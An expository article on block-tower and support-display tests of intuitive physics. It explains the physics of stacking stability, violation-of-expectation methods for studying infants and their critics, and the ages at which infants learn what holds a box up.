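# Block towers as tests of intuitive physics in infants and machines

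## What makes a stack of blocks stand, and why use one to test a mind?

Block-tower tests measure how well a person or a machine can judge whether a pile of objects will stay up. Psychologists use them to study intuitive physics, the fast expectations that people have without lessons about how objects move, rest and fall. People use intuitive physics when they move a cup back from the edge of a table, for example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes these predictions as quick, easy and mostly reasonable, though prone to systematic mistakes, and treats the ability to make them as a large part of common sense. Researchers still dispute whether infants start life with some of these expectations or learn them all from experience.

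Support displays and block towers are easy to confuse. A support display has one box and one platform. The experimenter places the box on the platform, against its side or clear of it, and lets go. A block tower is a stack of two or more blocks whose stability someone has to judge. Most infant studies use support displays, so the popular picture of a baby assessing a tower is usually wrong. Studies of adults use towers, sometimes very large ones, such as the towers of 11 to 21 blocks in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*.

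Researchers studied infants first. During the 1980s developmental psychologists devised ways to infer what infants expect from how long they look at an event, and around 1990 they began using these methods to study what infants understand about how objects are supported. Baillargeon, in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*, reviews experiments from 1992 onwards with infants aged 3 to 12.5 months, whose grasp of what holds a box up grew more exact with age. Research on adults had mostly used simpler scenes, such as two balls colliding or a ball leaving a spiral tube, and often focused on people's errors. When Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, showed adults virtual towers of ten blocks, they noted that there was little research on how people judge such scenes. Their proposal that people run a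 rough physical simulation in the mind is now known as the simulation account. AI researchers had long written programs to plan moves in a "blocks world", but its stacks were sets of symbols and could not topple. Towers that could topple entered AI research when Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, trained neural networks at Facebook to predict from a picture whether a tower would fall. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) used photographs of that team's wooden towers to test vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take images and text and answer in text.

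### The stability condition

The weight of a block on a table acts as if concentrated at the block's centre of mass, which is the exact middle if the block is uniform. The table can only push upwards, and only where it touches the block. If the centre of mass lies over the area of contact, a push from directly beneath can cancel the weight. If it lies past the table's edge, no such push is possible and the block tips.

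A tower obeys the same rule at every level. In *ShapeStacks*, Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) state it for stacks with one object per level: the stack stands if, and only if, at every level the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area of contact. They check from the top down, starting with whether the top block's centre of mass lies over the area where it touches the second block. If it does, they treat the two blocks as one object, find their joint centre of mass, and check whether that lies over the area of contact with the third. They repeat this down to the ground, and if the check fails at any level, at least part of the stack falls.

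The centre of mass of several equal, uniform blocks is the average of their individual centres. If each block is 1 unit wide and we measure sideways from the centre of the bottom block, that block extends from −0.5 to 0.5.

A staircase of three blocks, each shifted 0.4 of a block's width to the right of the one below, falls even though it looks safe, with 60% of each upper block's base resting on the block beneath. If the bottom block's centre is at 0, the other centres are at 0.4 and 0.8. The top block passes the check because its centre is only 0.4 from the middle block's centre. But the upper two blocks have their joint centre at (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6, past the bottom block's edge at 0.5, so they tip over together. Without the top block, the other two would have stood. The largest safe step for a staircase of n blocks is 1/n of a block's width, which is a third for three blocks and a tenth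 for ten.

Three blocks can also produce the opposite surprise, where adding a block keeps up a stack that would otherwise fall. If the second block is placed 0.6 to the right of the bottom one, its centre is 0.1 past the edge, and it falls when released. But if the builder holds it in place and sets a third block on top with its centre at 0.2, the joint centre of the upper two is (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. The bottom and middle blocks touch between 0.1 and 0.5, so the joint centre is over the contact, and the stack stands after the builder lets go. The third block acts as a counterweight, and works with its centre anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Groth and colleagues point out that nobody can build stacks of this sort from the bottom up by placing one object at a time.

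In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) call a tower locally stable if each block would rest safely on the one below with nothing on top of it, and globally stable if the tower as a whole stands. The staircase is locally stable but falls, and the counterweighted stack is locally unstable but stands, so someone who checks each pair of neighbours without adding up the load above will misjudge both.

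This mistake cannot show up with one box on a platform. Nothing sits on top of the box, so local and global stability are the same. If the box is rectangular and made of uniform material, a subject can always judge it by an even simpler rule, which is to check whether more than half of its base is on the platform. That rule fails for the staircase. A subject could therefore score perfectly on support displays with such boxes and still be unable to judge a tower, which is the main physical reason to keep the two kinds of test separate.

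A stack of blocks can lean further than most people would guess. *Overhang* (Paterson and Zwick, 2007) describes the classical solution, in which the top block sticks out by half its width beyond the second, the second by a quarter beyond the third, then a sixth, an eighth and so on. The combined centre of mass of the blocks above each edge lies exactly over that edge. Four blocks stacked this way at the edge of a table reach 25/24 of a width beyond it, so no part of the top block is above the table. With enough blocks, the overhang can grow without limit.

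Paterson and Zwick also show that the level-by-level check depends on each block resting on only one other. It fails for an upside-down triangle with one block at the bottom, two side by side on top of it, and three on those. The stack is symmetrical and its centre of mass is above the middle of the bottom block, but it collapses because the outer blocks of the top row push down the outer ends of the row beneath. They note that one published book of physics puzzles wrongly describes such triangles as balanced. A stack like this can stand only if some set of upward pushes between the blocks would hold every block in equilibrium, and checking this means solving a set of linear equations and inequalities. Researchers who use irregular towers generally use a physics program to work out what happens.

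### Why researchers like the task

Block towers are appealing largely because the question of whether one will stand has a right answer, which researchers call the ground truth. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, used piles of four blocks, one per level, and could calculate the answer from the blocks' coordinates. Hamrick and colleagues allowed a block to rest on several others, so they ran a physics program and counted a tower as unstable if any block fell within two seconds. Groth and colleagues used both methods and discarded every stack on which they disagreed. Researchers can also build a real tower and see whether it falls, which was one of the reasons Lerer and colleagues gave for choosing blocks. They stacked painted wooden cubes in front of a bedsheet, held a pole against the top one, quickly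 pulled the pole away and filmed the result. They used the pole on stable towers too, so that its presence would not reveal which towers were going to fall.

Whether a tower falls depends partly on how far a block must move before it counts as fallen. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* (Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl, 2026) used a simulation with a threshold of half a block's thickness over ten seconds. Towers close to the tipping point pose a harder problem, because an observer who cannot see the exact positions of the blocks has good reason to be unsure. *When it all falls down* argues that it would make no sense to mark such answers as errors, and kept only towers on which more than 55% of the judgments in a pilot study agreed with the program. That is sensible for comparing one person with another, but it also removes towers that fool most people, and those may be the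 most informative about how people reach their answers.

Researchers can adjust the difficulty of a block-tower test in small steps. Zhang and colleagues built a scale of what they call visual instability for piles of metre-wide blocks. A value of 4 means that somewhere in the pile, the centre of mass of the blocks above lies 0.4 metres to the side of the centre of the block beneath, 10 centimetres from its edge. A pile with a value of 1 is nearly straight. All the piles in their four test sets were stable, so the sets differed only in how unstable they looked. Researchers can also add blocks, or hold one feature constant while they vary another. Hamrick and colleagues, for example, made 108 towers that were all 1.6 metres tall but ranged from very stable to very unstable.

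The towers were all the same height so that subjects could not judge stability by height alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "If it's tall, it'll fall" as an example of a rule of thumb that someone might use instead of mental simulation. In a random collection of towers, the taller ones do tend to be less stable, so a subject using only this rule would score well. Height would then be a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. This kind of control is much harder with everyday scenes, where dozens of features vary together.

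A computer can also generate as many towers as anyone wants. Lerer and colleagues ran 180,000 simulations, and ShapeStacks contains 20,000 stacks. Huang and Liu (2023), in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, report that a ten-block stack has at least 1.14 × 10^50 possible arrangements, yet people judge such stacks correctly about 70% of the time. They conclude that past visual experience is unlikely to explain the performance on its own. The number of arrangements rules out the explanation that people remember the particular tower in front of them. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that people have learned some general cue from the few thousand piles of things they have seen, since a cue such as height or lean also applies to new towers.

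Zhang and colleagues found that if they placed each of four blocks anywhere at random on the one below, about 75% of the towers would be unstable, so a subject who always answered "it will fall" would be right about three times out of four. They instead drew the sideways shifts from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29 metres, which gave equal numbers of stable and unstable towers. A score of 60% or 70% on a balanced test like this should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

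Finally, the task does not, in principle, depend on language. Zhang and colleagues note that precursors of physical scene understanding appear in infants of 3 to 5 months, before their first words. A neural network trained only on pictures can output a probability that the tower will fall. In practice, though, the tests very often use words. According to Uddenberg and colleagues, nearly all research on human judgments of stability has directly asked some version of "Will this tower fall?" They tried to avoid this by showing adults a tower for one second and having them rebuild it from memory with a computer mouse, without mentioning stability. Vision-language models need the question in writing, so a wrong answer might reflect trouble with the picture or the wording as well as with the physics. Infants cannot answer a question or drag a block across a screen, but they can keep looking at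 a box that ought to have fallen.

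## How can looking time show what an infant expects?

In 1993 the psychologists Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon showed 4.5-month-old infants a gloved hand releasing a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, but the infants looked significantly longer when it was in midair. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, take this to mean that the infants expected the box to fall and were surprised when it stayed up. In this violation-of-expectation method, psychologists compare infants' responses to an event that breaks a physical rule with their responses to a similar event that follows it.

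Longer looking alone is weak evidence of what an infant expects, because a box hanging in space may simply be more eye-catching than a box on a platform. Needham and Baillargeon therefore ran a control in which the hand carried the box to the same two places but never let go, and the difference in looking disappeared. If the infants had just liked seeing a box in midair, they should have looked longer at it here too.

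The control is not perfect, since a hand that keeps hold of a box also stays next to it, and infants may like looking at hands. Needham, Baillargeon and Kaufman (1997) describe a related experiment that avoids this problem. In both events, a gloved hand placed a small box against a vertical surface and let go. The events differed only in the platform underneath, which either reached the box or stopped well below it. Infants of 5.5 months, and some of 4.5 months, looked longer when the platform was too short. The hand did the same thing in both events and the box ended up in the same place, so neither can explain the longer looking.

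Researchers call the infants' reaction "surprise", by which they mean only that the infant has detected a mismatch. Infants in these experiments rarely look surprised. According to Margoni and colleagues, they are more likely to go still and look serious. The infant may have predicted the fall before the hand let go, or may have worked out afterwards that the box should not have stayed up. Eye-tracking studies have found that infants sometimes look to where a hand is about to reach, so they can make predictions, but researchers cannot tell from total looking time whether an infant did so in a particular trial.

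### How the method grew out of habituation

For much of the 20th century, Jean Piaget's theory dominated research on infants' minds. Piaget observed that infants under eight or nine months do not usually search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that they do not yet understand that hidden objects still exist. Thomas Bower argued that infants might understand this but be unable to organise the search. He tried to test this by tracking infants' eyes as objects passed behind screens, but other researchers found flaws in the experiments or could not repeat the results.

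In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) used habituation, an established way of testing whether infants can tell two things apart. The experimenter shows one thing repeatedly until the infant's looking time falls to a set level, then alternates it with something new. Infants who look longer at the new thing must have noticed the difference.

In the 1985 experiment, the infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. An infant interested only in new movements should have looked longer at the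 possible event, because the shorter swing was new and the full swing was already familiar. When the experimenters placed the box out of the screen's path, the infants did not look longer at the full swing.

Over the next decade, researchers realised that violation-of-expectation tests did not need habituation. An ordinary habituation test needs early trials to make one of the two things shown later familiar, so that the other is new. But infants can already have an expectation about falling objects when they arrive at the laboratory, and Needham and Baillargeon showed them no trials before the test. Margoni and colleagues distinguish three purposes that earlier trials can serve when researchers do use them.

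Introduction trials, such as the repeated swings of the drawbridge, let infants get used to parts of the event so that they can concentrate on the violation when it comes.

Modulation trials show infants something that implies one of the later test events is impossible. In a 1994 experiment by Laura Kotovsky and Baillargeon, 11-month-olds watched a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. They then looked longer when a small cylinder knocked the bug to the end of the track than when a large one did. When the medium cylinder had instead knocked the bug to the end, infants looked equally long at both events, since any cylinder might be able to do that.

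In hint trials, which usually serve as a control, infants see a clue to how the experimenter might have produced an impossible event. Infants of 5.5 months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in a high window in the middle of the screen. They did not look longer if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. They seem to have worked out that one rabbit went behind the screen and the other came out.

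### How a trial ends, and who decides

Infants cannot say when they have seen enough, so the experimenter ends a trial when they look away. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies in which a trial ended once the infant had looked away for a set time, typically two seconds. Most of these studies also had a time limit, usually between 30 and 120 seconds. *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) ended a trial when the infant had looked away for more than four seconds, or after 30 seconds at most. It counted an infant as habituated when average looking time over two trials in a row had fallen to half the average of the first two.

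Usually a person decides when the infant has looked away, by watching the infant's face through a peephole or on a camera feed. This observer should not know which event the infant is seeing, because someone who expects a long look at the floating box might be slower to decide that the look has ended, and so produce the predicted result by accident. Kunin and colleagues found that about 74% of studies reported an observer who did not know at least the order of the events. Most of the rest did not say, though their set-ups may still have kept observers from knowing. In about 93% of studies, a second person checked the timings. Parents can also give the infant cues, so Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, asked them to keep their eyes closed while the infant sat on their lap.

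Even a well-run experiment gives little more than a yes or no. Margoni and colleagues warn that a difference in looking time twice as large in one task as in another does not mean the infants were twice as surprised. A "no" is especially hard to interpret, because infants may be tired or confused, or may not see the scene properly. In one experiment, 4.5-month-old girls reacted when an object rolled through an obstacle, but boys did not, probably because depth perception develops later in boys, so they could not tell whether the obstacle was in the way. With a different layout, both sexes reacted at 2.5 months.

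### What else might make infants look longer?

Critics have argued since the 1990s that infants in these experiments respond to what they see rather than to what they expect. Richard Bogartz, Leslie Cohen and others suspected that the trials before the test create the preference. Infants often prefer a familiar thing while they are still taking it in, and switch to new things once they have finished. In a 1982 study by Susan Rose and colleagues, 3.5-month-olds preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of looking at it, but a new one after 30. An infant who had not finished with the drawbridge's full swing might therefore want to see it again, and the full swing was the impossible event. (ManyBabies 5, a large-scale project described in a 2023 preprint, examines whether infants' preferences really shift in this way.)

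Margoni and colleagues reply that in a later version of the drawbridge experiment, the infants who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event. Those who never habituated had the most reason to keep studying the full swing, but they looked equally at both events. The objection also cannot apply to Needham and Baillargeon's floating box, because that experiment had no earlier trials to create a preference.

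Infants can also look longer because they prefer something about the event itself. Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson repeated the drawbridge experiment but habituated some infants to the 120-degree swing instead. Pätzold and Liszkowski report that the repeat reproduced the original effect, but that infants also looked longer at any 180-degree swing and at any event with a box. The impossible event has both, so infants could look at it longest even if they had forgotten the box. The original control counts against this explanation, because infants in it did not look longer at the full swing when the box stood out of its path. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, so the drawbridge experiment alone is weak evidence of what infants expect.

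In 1998, Marshall Haith raised a different worry, that infants may feel only a vague unease at odd events, with no idea of what is wrong. Margoni and colleagues answer that the same odd event surprises infants in one setting and not in another. Six-month-olds looked longer when a box vanished from behind a screen if they knew the box was inert. They did not look longer if they had seen the box move by itself and there was a second screen nearby, where it could have gone. If infants felt only vague unease, their looking time would not depend on whether they had an explanation for the disappearance.

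Infants also look longer at some events that are physically possible. At 7.5 months, they do so when a box stays up with only the middle third of its base on a narrow support. The box is stable because its centre of mass is over the support, but infants of that age seem to think that at least half the base must be supported. This is better evidence of an expectation than a reaction to a floating box, because only a mistaken expectation would make the event surprising. It does not show where the expectation comes from. Infants may look longer because they have rarely seen boxes balanced like this, but an infant who has learned from experience how boxes normally behave still has an expectation, even if it is a simple one.

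Haith and others also complained that researchers can never rule out every simple explanation, since critics can always invent another. Margoni and colleagues partly agree but argue that few of the alternatives are plausible. Bogartz and colleagues, for example, proposed that infants in the rabbit experiment watched the rabbit's face and took in only the strip of screen level with it. The tall rabbit's strip included part of the window, so that strip looked new. If so, infants would have to miss a window about seven times the size of the rabbit's face whenever the short rabbit went by, despite seeing it in the trials in between. That seems far-fetched, but judging plausibility requires some view of how infants think, which is what the two sides disagree about.

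Markus Paulus went further in a 2022 article titled "Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method? Not anymore". Kunin and colleagues cite it for the criticism, among others, that infants sometimes look longer at the expected event, which makes any result hard to interpret. Margoni and colleagues say that only a handful of experiments have had such reversed results, and suggest that the infants were doing something else at the same time. Baillargeon once saw a reversal in pilot work with simple support events. Infants tended to look longer at the possible event when a striking melody accompanied both events, and longer at the impossible event without the melody. The melody may have divided their attention. But researchers need to predict beforehand which event infants will look at longer, because a result tests very little if they can explain it in either direction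 after seeing it.

### What 76 studies show together

Kunin and colleagues tested the novelty objection on data from 76 studies, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They took three looking times from each study: the last trial before the test, the first expected event and the first unexpected event. The expected event always included some visual change, such as a new path for a moving object. The change in looking time from the last pre-test trial to the expected event therefore measures the effect of visual novelty, and the change from the expected event to the unexpected event measures the effect of the violation. An infant who looked for 7, 9 and 11 seconds would score 2 seconds on each measure.

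On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the last familiar trial. In standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing studies, both effects were small, at 0.290 for violations and 0.239 for novelty, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The studies averaged 25 infants each, and a study of that size will often miss an effect this small by chance.

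The effects of novelty and violations also depended on different factors. Novelty had a larger effect in studies that habituated infants than in studies that showed every infant a fixed number of trials, but violations did not. Violations had a smaller effect in studies of older infants, while the effect of novelty did not change reliably with age. If infants were reacting to visual novelty in both cases, the same factors should have influenced both effects.

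Part of this pattern results from how the scores are calculated. Habituated infants have a short last habituation trial by definition, and only the novelty score subtracts looking time on that trial. A comparison among infants in the habituation studies is more convincing. Infants who lost interest after fewer trials responded more strongly to novelty but no more strongly to violations. The finding about age is less informative because researchers may design simpler events for younger infants.

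Published studies may exaggerate the effect of violations if studies with disappointing results go unpublished. In one test, less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which is a typical sign of missing results, but another test found no excess of significant results. Two methods of correcting for unpublished studies reduced the effect from 0.290 to 0.166 and 0.228, both still reliably above zero. The effect was positive in 62 of the 76 studies, more than would be expected if infants were about as likely to look longer at either event.

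The analysis provides much less evidence about support. Only one of the 76 studies has "support" in its label, an unpublished online replication by three of the meta-analysis's authors. Needham and Baillargeon's experiment was ineligible because Kunin and colleagues required at least two trials before the test. The analysis also omits several papers in which infants preferred familiar or expected events, including one by Bogartz's group, because those papers did not report all the necessary figures. The meta-analysis is good evidence that infants' looking can reflect more than visual novelty, but it provides almost no direct evidence about whether 4.5-month-olds expect a box to fall.

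### Pupils, glances and brain activity

Infants look longer at both new and impossible events, by similar amounts, so researchers have searched for responses that distinguish the two. Dunn and Bremner habituated 20 six-month-olds to a film in which a hand placed a toy behind a screen and the screen dropped to reveal it. Half the infants then saw the hand hide a new toy and the screen drop to reveal that toy, which was new but possible. The others saw the hand hide the usual toy and the screen drop to reveal a different one, which was impossible. Looking time rose in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. But only the infants who saw the impossible event glanced at their parent more often, about 1.9 times on the first test trial compared with 0.4 on the last habituation trial. These glances may be a better sign of surprise than looking time, though ten infants per group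 is too few to be sure.

Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light, and they respond within seconds. Pätzold and Liszkowski used pupil size to compare infants' reactions to the same picture after different events. A toy moved into a doorway and either stopped there or moved on out of sight. The door closed for two seconds, then opened on an empty space. At 18 months, infants' pupils were larger when the toy should still have been there. The 10-month-olds showed no such difference, although looking-time studies suggest that much younger infants remember hidden objects. Either the 10-month-olds did not keep the toy in mind, or their pupil size did not reflect it.

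Electrodes on the scalp give even finer timing. In a 2006 study by Andrea Berger and colleagues, 7-month-olds watched films of simple addition and subtraction, some with the wrong result. For example, a hand added a second object behind a screen, but only one was there at the end. Between 330 and 530 milliseconds after the screen dropped, the infants' brains responded differently to wrong and right totals, in a way that resembles adults' response to errors. The researchers analysed only infants who had looked longer at the wrong totals, so the result helps explain what long looks mean but can't show how common they are.

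Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults as they watched films like those made for infants. The first of two experiments included films about support. Areas involved in directing attention responded more to unexpected events than to expected ones, but the brain's early visual areas did not. One area that helps predict physical events also responded more when the violation was physical. Differences in how the films looked therefore do not seem to explain the adults' reactions. Infants' brains may work differently, and adult scans cannot show why infants keep looking.

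How infants handle an object afterwards is stronger evidence of what they expected, at least for support. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds who had seen an object stay in midair were more likely to drop it when given it. Those who had seen an object apparently pass through something solid tended to bang it instead. A general interest in odd objects would not explain why the infants' actions matched the violation they had seen. However, these infants were more than twice as old as those in Needham and Baillargeon's study and had months of experience dropping things.

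Differences between individual infants also persist over time. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson reported in 2021 that the infants who responded most strongly at 11 months to an object passing through an obstacle also responded most strongly at 17 months to an object staying up without support. The responses at 17 months predicted how much parents said, when the children were three, that their children wanted explanations for things they did not understand, but not how much the children liked new things. Margoni and colleagues count this persistence among the method's strengths, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that looking times are mostly noise. But a strong response may reflect curiosity rather than a better grasp of physics, since one of two infants who are equally sure that a box will fall may still lose interest sooner when it does not.

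## What do infants expect to hold a block up, and at what age?

At 3 months, infants seem to think that a box will stay up as long as it touches a platform somewhere. They do not take the box's shape into account until shortly after their first birthday. Baillargeon and colleagues worked out the steps in between by having a hand release a box on, against or clear of a platform, and checking at what ages infants looked longer if the box stayed up when it should have fallen. Baillargeon treats each step as a simple rule that infants form and later refine.

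### From any contact to the shape of the whole box

Infants' first rule is that a box stays up if it touches the platform. Three-month-olds look longer when the box stays in midair, but not when it stays up while touching only the platform's side. Early results suggested that they also show little surprise when a hand releases the box under the top of an open platform and it doesn't fall.

Infants next learn that the platform has to be underneath the box. Girls reach this step at about 4.5 months and boys at 5 to 5.5 months. Baillargeon attributes the lag to boys' later development of depth perception. At this stage, infants think any overlap is enough, so they expect the box to stay even when only the leftmost 15% of its base rests on the platform.

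By about 6.5 months they expect that box to fall, though they accept one with 70% of its base on the platform. They may be too strict at first. Baillargeon (2002), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*, mentions preliminary data in which infants of this age accepted a box with 66% of its base on the platform but not one with 50%. Older infants accept both. The younger infants' caution is sensible, because a uniform rectangular box at 50% is exactly at its tipping point and a slight nudge would bring it down.

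The half-the-base rule wrongly predicts that a box will fall when only the middle third of its base rests on a narrow platform. Wang, Zhang and Baillargeon reported in 2016 that young infants treat some possible support events as unexpected, and 7.5-month-olds look longer when a box stays up this way. Infants begin to accept such a box at about 8 months, according to Baillargeon (2001), or 8.5 months, according to the 2002 review. Researchers mostly look for events that start to surprise infants, so they could easily miss other changes like this one, in which an event stops surprising them.

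The last known step concerns lopsided boxes. Infants see an L-shaped box with exactly half its base on a platform. In one display the tall half is on the platform. In the other the short half is, so the box should fall. At about 12.5 months, infants look longer at the second display, while younger infants look briefly and equally at both.

How much of the base is supported is a poor guide to whether an asymmetrical box will stand. Suppose the box is 2 units wide, with one half 1 unit tall and the other 3 units tall, so that the tall half has three quarters of the weight. Measured from the short end, the centres of the two halves are at 0.5 and 1.5, so the box's centre of mass is at (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5) / 4 = 1.25. A platform under the tall half runs from 1 to 2, so the box stands. A platform under the short half ends at 1, so the centre of mass is 0.25 past the edge and the box falls.

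According to Baillargeon, even 12.5-month-olds expect a box to stay only if more of it is over the platform than off it. This rule differs from the physical one because it ignores how far each part is from the edge. For example, a box could consist of a column 1 unit wide and 4 tall, with a foot 1 unit tall that sticks out 3 units to one side. If the foot is on the platform and the column hangs past the edge, only three sevenths of the box is over the platform, so by the infants' rule it should fall. But the box stands, because the long foot acts as a counterweight and puts the centre of mass about 0.36 units inside the edge. A 7-month-old who looked only at the base, three quarters of which is on the platform, would correctly expect the box to stay.

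The L-shaped tests also use a still display with the box already in place, whereas in the earlier steps infants watch a hand let go of the box. This difference could explain some of the delay until 12.5 months, but it can't explain all of it, because 11-month-olds respond to the same still displays after a few minutes of training.

### Results that complicate the sequence

Dan, Omori and Tomiyasu (2000), in *Development of infants' intuitions about support relations*, used a setup slightly closer to a block tower, with one box on top of another. They showed 41 infants three events. In the stable event, the upper box sat in the middle of a wide box. In the unstable event, it sat in the middle of a narrow one. In the impossible event, it stayed in place at the extreme end of a wide box.

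Infants aged 4 to 6.5 months looked for equally long at all three events. Those aged 6.5 to 10 months looked slightly longer at the impossible event, and those aged 10 to 13 months looked reliably longer at the unstable and impossible events. A second experiment indicated that the infants were not simply reacting to differences in the boxes' layout.

These ages do not match Baillargeon's very well. By her ages, a box at the extreme end of its support should surprise infants clearly, not just slightly, from 6.5 months. The oldest infants also looked longer at a balanced box, months after they should have learned that a balanced box stays up. Baillargeon cites the study as evidence that infants who accept a balanced box still have to learn how wide the platform must be. The older infants may instead have known the box could stay up but noticed how easily it would tip. Looking time cannot distinguish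 between an event that seems impossible and one that seems precarious. The groups were also small, averaging about 14 infants, and the middle one included infants from both sides of the 8-month step.

The smallest block tower is one box on another. An infant needs no more understanding of support to judge it than to judge a box on a platform, because nothing rests on the upper box.

Infants also do not expect every box to need support. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* summarizes a 2009 study by Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon in which 5-month-olds watched a box stay in midair after its release. They were surprised if they had seen the box move only when a hand pushed it, but not if they had seen it move by itself. The infants seem to have reasoned that a box that can move itself might also hold itself up. The rules in Baillargeon's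 sequence therefore apply to inert objects, and an experimenter testing the rules has to make sure that the box looks inert.

The result with the self-moving box is hard to explain if infants merely notice unfamiliar sights. If so, both events should have looked equally odd, because five-month-olds have presumably seen few boxes hover, whether self-moving or not.

### How infants might learn the rules

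Baillargeon proposes that infants revise a rule when they notice that similar events turn out differently and their current rule does not explain the difference. If a box on a table sometimes stays and sometimes falls, the infant starts to look for the condition that determines which happens. If the box always stays, the infant learns no new rule, however many boxes the infant sees.

Infants' opportunities to see objects fall could explain some of the ages at which these expectations appear. From birth, infants have many chances to see objects fall through the air. Baillargeon gives the examples of parents dropping peas into pots and clothes into hampers, and of pacifiers falling when infants open their mouths. But adults rarely put things down on the very edge of a table, so infants seldom see an object fall because too little of it was on the surface. At about 6 months, infants learn to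 sit without help, which frees their hands to put cups, spoons and rattles on tables, and some of these fall off. At about 6.5 months, they begin to take into account how much of an object rests on the surface.

The timing fits but is only suggestive, because infants change in many other ways at around 6 months. A better test is to show infants the missing evidence early. Baillargeon's laboratory began to do this with 5-month-olds, who watched a box fall when a hand left it on the platform's edge and stay when the hand put it fully on the platform. The laboratory described its first results as extremely encouraging. If further tests confirm them, infants can learn this rule by watching, without sitting at a table and dropping things.

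The fuller evidence comes from attempts to teach infants about lopsided boxes before the usual age of 12.5 months. In the basic version, 11.5-month-olds watched a hand place a box on a platform with half its base overhanging. The box stayed when its larger end was on the platform and fell when its smaller end was. The infants saw one pair of these events with a box shaped like a letter B on its side and another with a triangular box. They then saw the two still displays of the L-shaped box, which was new to them, and looked longer at the one that should have fallen.

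Baillargeon and colleagues then varied the training to find out when it stopped working.

| Training before the L-shaped displays | Age in months | Did infants look longer at the impossible display? |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes of different shapes and colours | 11.5 | Yes |
| Two triangles of different colours | 11.5 | Yes |
| The same box in both pairs | 11.5 | No |
| Two boxes, but the hand lifts and drops the one that falls | 11.5 | No |
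| Two boxes, but the one that falls has only 25% of its base on the platform | 11.5 | No |
| Two boxes | 11 | No |
| Three boxes | 11 | Yes |
| Outcomes reversed, so that boxes stay only with the smaller end on the platform | 11 and 11.5 | No |

Infants showed no preference after the versions with the dropped box and the 25% overlap, although both could have taught them that a box falls when its tall side faces a certain way. That association alone therefore does not explain the success of the basic training. The falls in these two versions would have taught infants nothing new about support, because they already knew that a box falls when a hand drops it or leaves most of its base hanging.

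The infants needed very little training. Baillargeon and DeJong (2017), in *Explanation-based learning in infancy*, attribute this to explanation-based learning, a process that researchers had already studied in machine learning. The learner uses existing knowledge to explain the first example and turns the explanation into a general rule that keeps only the features that matter. The learner then checks the rule against a few more examples and adopts it if it works.

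For the lopsided box, the process might go like this. The infant expects the box to stay, because half its base is on the platform, but it falls. The infant already thinks that bigger things are heavier, so it concludes that the big end pulled the small end down. The rule leaves out colour and exact shape, because they play no part in this explanation. When the second box behaves the same way, the infant accepts the rule and can apply it to an L-shaped box. The need for a second example as a check would explain why seeing one box, however often, was not enough for infants at 11.5 months.

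The explanation assumes that infants think about weight, and there is some evidence that they do. Baillargeon describes an experiment in which 10-month-olds first held two cylinders of the same size, one yellow and one blue. They then saw the yellow cylinder roll down a ramp and move a box, and the blue one hit the same box without moving it. Infants who had felt that the cylinders were equally light looked longer at the box that didn't move than infants who had felt that the yellow one was much heavier.

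Infants' failure to learn from the reversed training can be explained in two ways. They may be unable to learn a rule that makes no physical sense. A learner that only counted how often things happen might also fail, if it had already stored enough everyday observations of lopsided objects to contradict the training. Baillargeon acknowledged this in 2002 and planned an experiment to separate the two accounts. Infants would hold the boxes before training, and for half of them the larger end would secretly be the lighter one. If infants learn by explanation, that half should fail, even though they see the same events as the others.

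Baillargeon and DeJong later reported teaching experiments with 260 infants aged 11 and 12 months. When the events were easy to explain, 11-month-olds learned the rule from three boxes and 12-month-olds from two. When the researchers made the events hard to explain, the infants did not learn the rule. This supports explanation-based learning better than the reversed training alone does, because a learner who needs only a regular pattern should have less trouble with events that are hard to explain.

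Infants who can learn the rule from six short trials still take until 12.5 months to learn it at home, where they rarely see someone place a lopsided box half off a shelf, first one way round and then the other. The experiments show what infants can learn from well-chosen evidence, but infants may usually learn the rule in a different way. Baillargeon also asked whether infants would still remember a week later what they had learned.

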